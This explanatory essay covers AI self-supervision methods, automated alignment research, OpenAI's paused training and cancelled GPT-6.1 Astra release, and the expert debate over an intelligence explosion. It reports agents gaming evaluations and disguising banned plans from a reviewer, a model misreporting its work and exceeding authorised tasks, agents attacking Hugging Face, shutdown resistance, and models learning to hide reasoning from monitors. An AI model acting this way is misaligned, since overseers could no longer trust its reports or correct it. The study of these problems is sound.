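One of their experiments also shows the risk of giving a judge only general principles. When the reward was the specification score alone, harmful tool use rose from the untrained model's 22.6 to 26.7. The rubric score alone lowered it to 16.1 but did not help with Agentic Misalignment. Combining the two scores worked much better, perhaps because an answer that exploits a vague principle often fails a specific rubric item.

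Zhang and colleagues ran only one round. In another round, the trained model would be the judge, and its standards might have shifted during training. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that a self-improving system's own scores can rise while its performance on outside tests falls. They add that if such a system also revises its criteria, its scores may rise only because it is measuring something different.

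Small models may not judge well enough to supervise themselves, so researchers at Samsung used larger models as judges. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) took four models of 1 to 2 billion weights and first trained away any safe behaviour they had already learned. They then trained the models in rounds, using a method called Self-MOA. In each round, helper models rewrote harmful requests to disguise their purpose, and the small model answered each one several times. One larger model scored the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. When the answers differed enough, the method paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones and trained the small model to prefer the better of each pair. It also trained the helpers on requests that had worked as attacks, so that later attacks targeted the model's current weaknesses.

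Self-MOA improved safety by 41.2 per cent on a collection of attacks, but the baseline was a model that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe. The more useful comparison is with the same models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples. Self-MOA did 17.1 per cent better than those on the attacks, with as little as one eleventh of the data. Saha and colleagues used different models for the final scoring, which makes it less likely that the small models had only learned to score well with the judges used in training. However, the final scorers could still make some of the same mistakes as those judges.

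### Rewriting the text a model learns from

All these methods start after pretraining, when a model has already learned from whatever was in its training text. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous documents from that text, but a model that never sees a bad passage gets no practice in responding well to one. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a finished model to intervene during pretraining.

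Self-Improving Pretraining cuts documents into chunks of 128 tokens. The new model is given the text so far and has to write the next chunk. The finished model rewrites the original chunk if it is unsafe or poorly written, but leaves the earlier text unchanged. If the earlier text contains the start of an abusive rant, for example, the new model learns to continue it decently. The finished model also compares the original chunk, the rewritten one and the new model's attempts, and training favours the version it judges best. Early on, the new model's attempts are poor, so it learns mostly from the original and rewritten chunks. As its attempts improve, they begin to be judged best.

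Tan and colleagues at Meta applied this to a model with 1.4 billion weights that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Compared with further ordinary pretraining, the new method improved factual accuracy by 36.2 per cent and safety by 18.5 per cent in relative terms, and it won up to 86.3 per cent of quality comparisons. When they trained the model from scratch, safety improved by 14.4 per cent.

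The judge needed training as well. For one version, a larger Llama model deliberately spoiled good passages, and the judge earned a reward for identifying the original. At first it tended to choose whichever passage seemed more complete, even if the other fitted the context better. Training corrected this because the researchers knew which passage was spoiled. They had no known answers for safety, so they had the larger Llama model judge each passage eight times and kept only the passages on which it gave the same verdict every time. This removes inconsistent verdicts, but the judge still learns any mistake the larger model makes consistently.

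Human text can mislead the judge too, because the judge is instructed to assume that the human continuation is accurate when it judges facts. If a web page wrongly lists 400 grams of flour in a pancake recipe for six people, the judge may well mark down a model that correctly writes 450.

This substitute reaches further than the others because it influences what a model learns before anyone has tested it. It would also be hard to review, since the finished model can intervene in every 128 tokens of a huge collection. Reviewers would also need to check the rewriter for hidden traits, like the love of wolves that was passed on through lists of numbers.

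### AI systems that look for the fixes

In the methods described so far, people design the training and a model makes the judgements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, handed much of the design to AI as well. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and reward hacking.

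Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and its colleagues' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any scores. A monitoring model, also Opus 4.8, then read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model. An approved method could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, after which a separate program scored it. The program measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

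closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. For each fault, the program combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60 per cent but its geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not score well by doing well on one test and ignoring another.

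People chose the faults, the tests and the rules, and kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents. The best method improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults, and nearly always reduced the fault in *Petri*, an auditing tool in which the model faces invented situations over several turns. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests. This strongly suggests that using several different tests partly replaces a human judge.

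They compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven faults that the researchers tackled, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the cost of processors. A researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200.

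The comparison is not fair, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Starting an agent from a human idea did not help, although all the agents had already read the human literature on the subject. Of their methods for flattery, 98 per cent were variations on one known approach. The agents seem very good at trying out and combining ideas that people already had.

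The monitors also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score better by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. These figures cover only detected cheating, and Opus 4.8 both committed and confirmed it. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

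A more basic limit is that the agents need a test to improve on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear measure of success and is hard for people to judge. Automated research might then produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, containing errors that neither the agents nor the people noticed, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. This is worse than an obvious failure, because developers who know they have failed can stop.

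Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also expect problems that appear only after days of independent activity to take much longer to fix than those they studied, because each attempt would need a long run. Safety might then improve more slowly than ability, even with tireless researchers.

### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

People want substitutes for human judgement partly because they expect AI systems to become too capable for humans to judge. Systems can also become too capable for a model to judge. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI supervision could work for very capable systems if the supervisor became more capable along with them and kept the goals its developers intended. Most experiments since then have used a supervisor at least as capable as the learner.

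| Method | Learner | Supervisor | Supervisor's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Up to 52 billion weights | A similar language model | About equal |
| SIGMA | 27 billion weights | The same model | Equal |
| Self-MOA | 1 to 2 billion weights | Judges with 8 and 13 billion | Greater |
| Self-Improving Pretraining | 1.4 billion weights | A model with 8 or 120 billion | Greater |
| Automated researchers, main experiments | Mostly 2 to 7 billion weights | Claude Opus 4.8 | Much greater |
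| Automated researchers, final experiment | Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Slightly less |

Only the last row tests the difficult case. Chen and colleagues asked Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received only a little of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score in the Petri audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's training, scores 72 per cent.

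That is remarkably close for so little data, but Sonnet was only slightly weaker than the other model, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet was also trying to improve the Petri score, which had served as an independent check in the main experiments, so the 65 per cent may overstate its success. The experiment suggests that a slightly weaker model can do useful safety work when it can use an audit to measure its progress. It does not show that a much weaker model could recognise faults that the stronger one could hide. Researchers could test that by widening the capability gap and planting a fault that the supervisor had no test for.

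### Why a judge should not see everything

In the RL version of SIGMA, the judge saw only the model's final answer and not its written reasoning, although a judge that sees more of a model's work should catch more mistakes. OpenAI also avoids training on its models' written reasoning, as METR noted when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol.

A judge in training changes the model, whereas a monitor only observes it. Suppose a coding model writes "I'll change the tests so they pass" and then does so. If the judge penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence, and training rewards both equally. A monitor that relied on such sentences would then miss the silent cheating.

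If the judge cannot see the reasoning, it may reward a good answer that the model reached dishonestly, much as RLVR can reward a model that finds the right amount of flour through faulty reasoning. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the reasoning to a separate monitor whose verdicts are not used in the reward. OpenAI has long monitored its most advanced RL runs and its internal use of new models, and said in August 2026 that it was extending its monitoring of written reasoning. But if developers repeatedly change the training until the monitor stops flagging problems, they may still teach the model to hide its reasoning, though more slowly.

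SIGMA's other version does train the model to imitate the written reasoning behind its best answers. It scored better than the RL version on Agentic Misalignment, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether its reasoning remains as useful to a monitor. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model that behaves better in tests and one whose reasoning they can trust more.

### Deciding whether training may continue

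However a model learns, people can still decide whether to keep it. In other industries where accidents kill, companies often have to write a *safety case* before deploying a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to explain why its tests are enough, not just list the ones the system passed. For a coding agent, the developers might argue that it cannot reach customer data, that a monitor stops it if it tries, and that the monitor caught nearly all such attempts in trials. Critics can then challenge any of these claims.

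A safety case for a *training run* would be harder to write, because the developers would have to argue about a model that does not exist yet, and evidence from smaller models might not apply to it. But waiting until release to write one may be too late. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of models that included an unreleased one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

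In August 2026, OpenAI came closer to asking for a safety case before training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned RL run while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment". That phrase doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough or who could dispute it, and a real safety case has to answer both questions.

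OpenAI has also made its tests harder for models to recognise by replaying real situations, which probably look less like tests than invented ones do. Before it brought back a model that had misbehaved during long tasks inside the company, OpenAI replayed some of the situations where it had misbehaved, with a new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. But replays only cover failures that somebody has already noticed.

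### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The new model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back with the user.

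NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model suffered less from "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain spoke of a trade-off. One could arise because a model rewarded for finishing difficult tasks may learn both to try harder and to ignore a limit that stands in the way. An automatic judge that only checked whether the task was finished would have counted both as progress.

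The cancelled release is good evidence that a human filter at the end of training can work even when a company has strong reasons to ignore it. OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin, and Anthropic released a new model on the day the news broke. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. We also can't tell from one cancelled release how many faults such tests miss, particularly in a model that has become better at hiding what it did.

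The decision kept the model away from users but did not remove what it had learned. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further with RL for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That may well fix the problem, but if the company trains against the tests that stopped the release, passing them will be much weaker evidence than it would have been in September. OpenAI would then need new tests kept out of training, like the ones Chen and colleagues hid from their agents.

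## Why are some experts worried, and why are others not?

Experts who know the same experiments and incidents reach opposite conclusions. Those who are worried usually believe that learning will soon run without people, that a system learning alone will acquire aims that conflict with ours, and that people will not be able to correct it in time. A sceptic needs to reject only one of these claims, so the two sides often argue about different things. Many of these experts also run or work for companies that stand to gain or lose depending on the answer.

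### Will learning soon run without people?

The most detailed case that it will comes from a September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They estimate that once models match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

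Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The paper measures this with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency also doubles the automated workforce. In the simplest model of this kind, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long later doublings take if the first takes six months.

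| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 1.6 months | 0.3 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They admit that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

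The model also breaks down in the bottom row, where an *r* of 1.9 would fit infinitely many doublings into less than two years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that this kind of runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He argues that they neglect the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. A large training run can take three months or more, so a company could hardly double its efficiency every ten days by training a new model each time. It would have to keep improving the same model, and nobody knows how far that can go. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

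Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This shortage matters less for mathematics and programming than for subjects such as biology, where feedback is slower. Helen Toner, who heads a think-tank at Georgetown University, adds in the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that paying customers compete with researchers for the same chips, which slows research on new models.

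John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that much has changed. He told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help build the next. He said that attempts to have models improve other models, like the experiments of Andrej Karpathy, who now works for Anthropic, have brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

The Hindustan Times reports that Karpathy had cut the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours before he left an AI agent to work on it for a week. The agent cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes, an improvement of 18 per cent. Among other changes, it chose better starting values and let the model attend to a longer stretch of text. None of these changes was new, but Karpathy, one of the most experienced people in the field, had missed them.

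This result fits both views. Each change was minor, as Thickstun would expect. But ten rounds that each cut the time by 18 per cent would make training about seven times as fast, without any creative leap. A week's experiment on a small chatbot cannot show whether an agent would complete ten such rounds before it ran out of easy changes.

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told the Associated Press that AI companies are much closer to bigger leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's own charts, which show AI doing more and more of the research, and called the attempt to automate it fully "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The trend is real, but the charts count work that people still supervise, so they can't show how well the research would go unsupervised.

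Some forecasts are very early. Clark thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to create its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the reference list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Clark and Musk both have companies to promote, and investors like to hear that progress will be fast. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI has raised $20 billion in a single funding round.

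Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong approach. In Paris in September, he called them very limited and said they are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence"* (2026). He wants machines to model how the physical world works and predict how it will change, instead of predicting the next word.

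LeCun may be right about human-like intelligence, but the worry would remain, because an agent can speed up a training program without knowing what happens to a dropped cup, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on language models. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the answer. He runs AMI Labs, which is developing his alternative, and Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own venture.

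### Would its aims conflict with ours?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known modern argument for worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will sacrifice anything the objective leaves out, if doing so helps. It will also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective when it is off. Norbert Wiener had anticipated much of this argument in 1960. Better learning makes the problem worse because the machine pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

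Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose an assistant estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 points. If it drops the plan, the result is 0. If it asks first, and the user vetoes the plan whenever it is bad, the average is 6. The assistant does best by leaving the decision to the user, but it would gain nothing by asking if it were certain that the plan was worth 10 points.

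This works only if the user can tell a good plan from a bad one, and people may lose that ability as systems become more capable. The assistant may also become certain too soon, for instance after a few generous ratings.

Russell's picture only partly fits language models. Nobody gives them one fixed objective, and they first learn from human text, so some people expect them to behave roughly as humans do. Byrnes granted that today's chatbots pick up human norms this way. But human-like behaviour can still be bad. The Hugging Face agents knew their attack was unethical, and most joined it anyway, as people sometimes do when everyone around them has already started.

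Bengio's recent position, at least in the September paper with Chan and colleagues, is less sweeping than Russell's. Chan and colleagues argue that as people take less part in AI research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice bad aims in a system. They don't argue that a system learning alone must acquire such aims. But a system that had them could "poison" the development of its successors or escape the environment its developers confined it to. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues say, this could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction. Bengio has a professional stake in this too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI.

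Bad aims could also spread without a faulty reward. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, describes the fear that self-copying systems would compete much as living things do, and that those best at getting money and computing power would grow fastest. If two kinds of system started in equal numbers, and one doubled every month while the other stayed the same, the first would outnumber the second by about 1,000 to 1 after ten months, without anyone having chosen that outcome. But this could happen only if the systems could pay for their own chips and avoid deletion, and for now people control both the chips and the payments.

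The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this thinking. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect companies and governments to manage AI with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a system's bad aims lead to disaster, very speculative. They think a model's aims matter less than what the organisation using it allows it to do.

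Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, likewise wants AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". The goal is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the limits will hold, and Microsoft has an interest in sounding reassuring. The incidents of 2026 give some support to the calm view, since they hurt nobody and did little economic damage. They also give some support to the worried view, because OpenAI's limits failed even though it is among the richest and most experienced organisations in the field.

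LeCun is still not worried. In the headline of an October interview by Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he also calls Amodei "deluded". In Paris he said that talk of existential danger was partly a way for people to wrap themselves in ethics, and spoke of "an enormous superiority complex". That may be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger.

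### Can people correct it in time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that they can, but only if the industry slows down. He says two things convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed him what a swarm of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

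He describes the agents as acting like "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. That overstates the evidence, because the agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little left to lose. But his warning does not depend on their devotion, because agents that were each only trying to pass a test could do the same damage if they all found that an attack would help them pass.

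Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones. Byrnes doubts that they will, at least for systems that learn mainly by reinforcement.

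In his second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises the laws he proposes instead:

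- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like that of an employee.
- Companies might have to wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

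Amodei said Anthropic's own 14-day wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Amodei's critics often point to his company's interests. Anthropic was one of the two leading companies when he called for everyone to slow down, and a leader gains if its rivals stop trying to catch up. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and investors. Amodei was at the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, before the company's listing, and published the second essay 11 days later. But delaying its next model costs Anthropic money and gives its rivals time, and it is asking for laws that would bind Anthropic too. His motives are probably mixed, and we can't judge from them whether he is right about the danger.

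Others think he does not go nearly far enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote on the day the second essay came out that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do this. The physicist Max Tegmark, who led the 2023 call for a pause, compares the race to driving down a motorway with the accelerator on the floor and your eyes closed.

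In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports many of the proposed laws but thinks Amodei merely asserts that good choices can make the risks very small. He argues that Amodei has to believe this because he could not otherwise justify building the technology. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices push other companies to match them. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" and says the company also pulls its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about whether similarly careful work will be enough for much more capable ones.

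Some of the most serious warnings come from people inside the companies. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Meaningful risk" is a vague phrase that could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, so this warning was unusual for him. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on the problem. People who take such jobs naturally believe the danger is real, but they also tend to know more about it than outsiders.

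Scribner reports that some industry figures instead blame the year's incidents on failings by OpenAI and other companies, and see the milestones in self-improvement as mostly automated coding. Their view gained some support when it emerged that independent security researchers had used Claude to break into OpenAI in July. If outsiders could get in, the company's defences probably had weaknesses that ordinary security work could fix.

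Negligence would be a reassuring explanation only if companies stopped being negligent. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. It is hard to judge that number without knowing how many tasks the models carried out. If they carried out a billion, 50,000 incidents would be one in 20,000. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be useful whichever explanation is right, because they would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

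### Who agreed to slow down, and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitments in the post. OpenAI has admitted, in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that it has not yet found a safe way to let AI take over all the work of building its successors. It is pursuing this anyway, partly because an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

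President Trump refused. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* was equally hostile for the opposite reason, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Neither reply addresses whether people could correct a dangerous system in time. Trump's answer makes sense if the main danger is that a rival wins, but winning is worth much less if the winner cannot control what it has built.

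Chan and colleagues, several of whom work for the leading companies, ask governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated and to develop ways of slowing it. They want these measures ready in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

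### Sutton and the case for succession

Richard Sutton accepts more of the worried experts' premises than most optimists do, but he welcomes what follows from them. At a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and said the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He expected superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop.

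Sutton gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year. He argued that nobody can stop the research because no single authority decides for humanity. He said researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concluded that digital intelligences or augmented humans will succeed people as they are now. He thinks we can choose to see them as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

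Sutton accepts that AI could do harm, but he blames the dangers on people. He wants to change the world in which AI systems live so that they see cooperation as natural. He also believes that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", which could become authoritarian. Chan and colleagues share his fear of concentrated power, but they expect an intelligence explosion to concentrate power further. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, co-wrote their paper.

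Sutton seems to have less of a commercial interest than the company leaders, since the Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded, gives its research away. But he infers too quickly that what will happen is good. Even if more intelligent beings will inevitably gain power, they might use it cruelly, or might not be conscious and so have no experiences worth valuing. Parents can be proud of children who surpass them, but they usually also want to stay alive.
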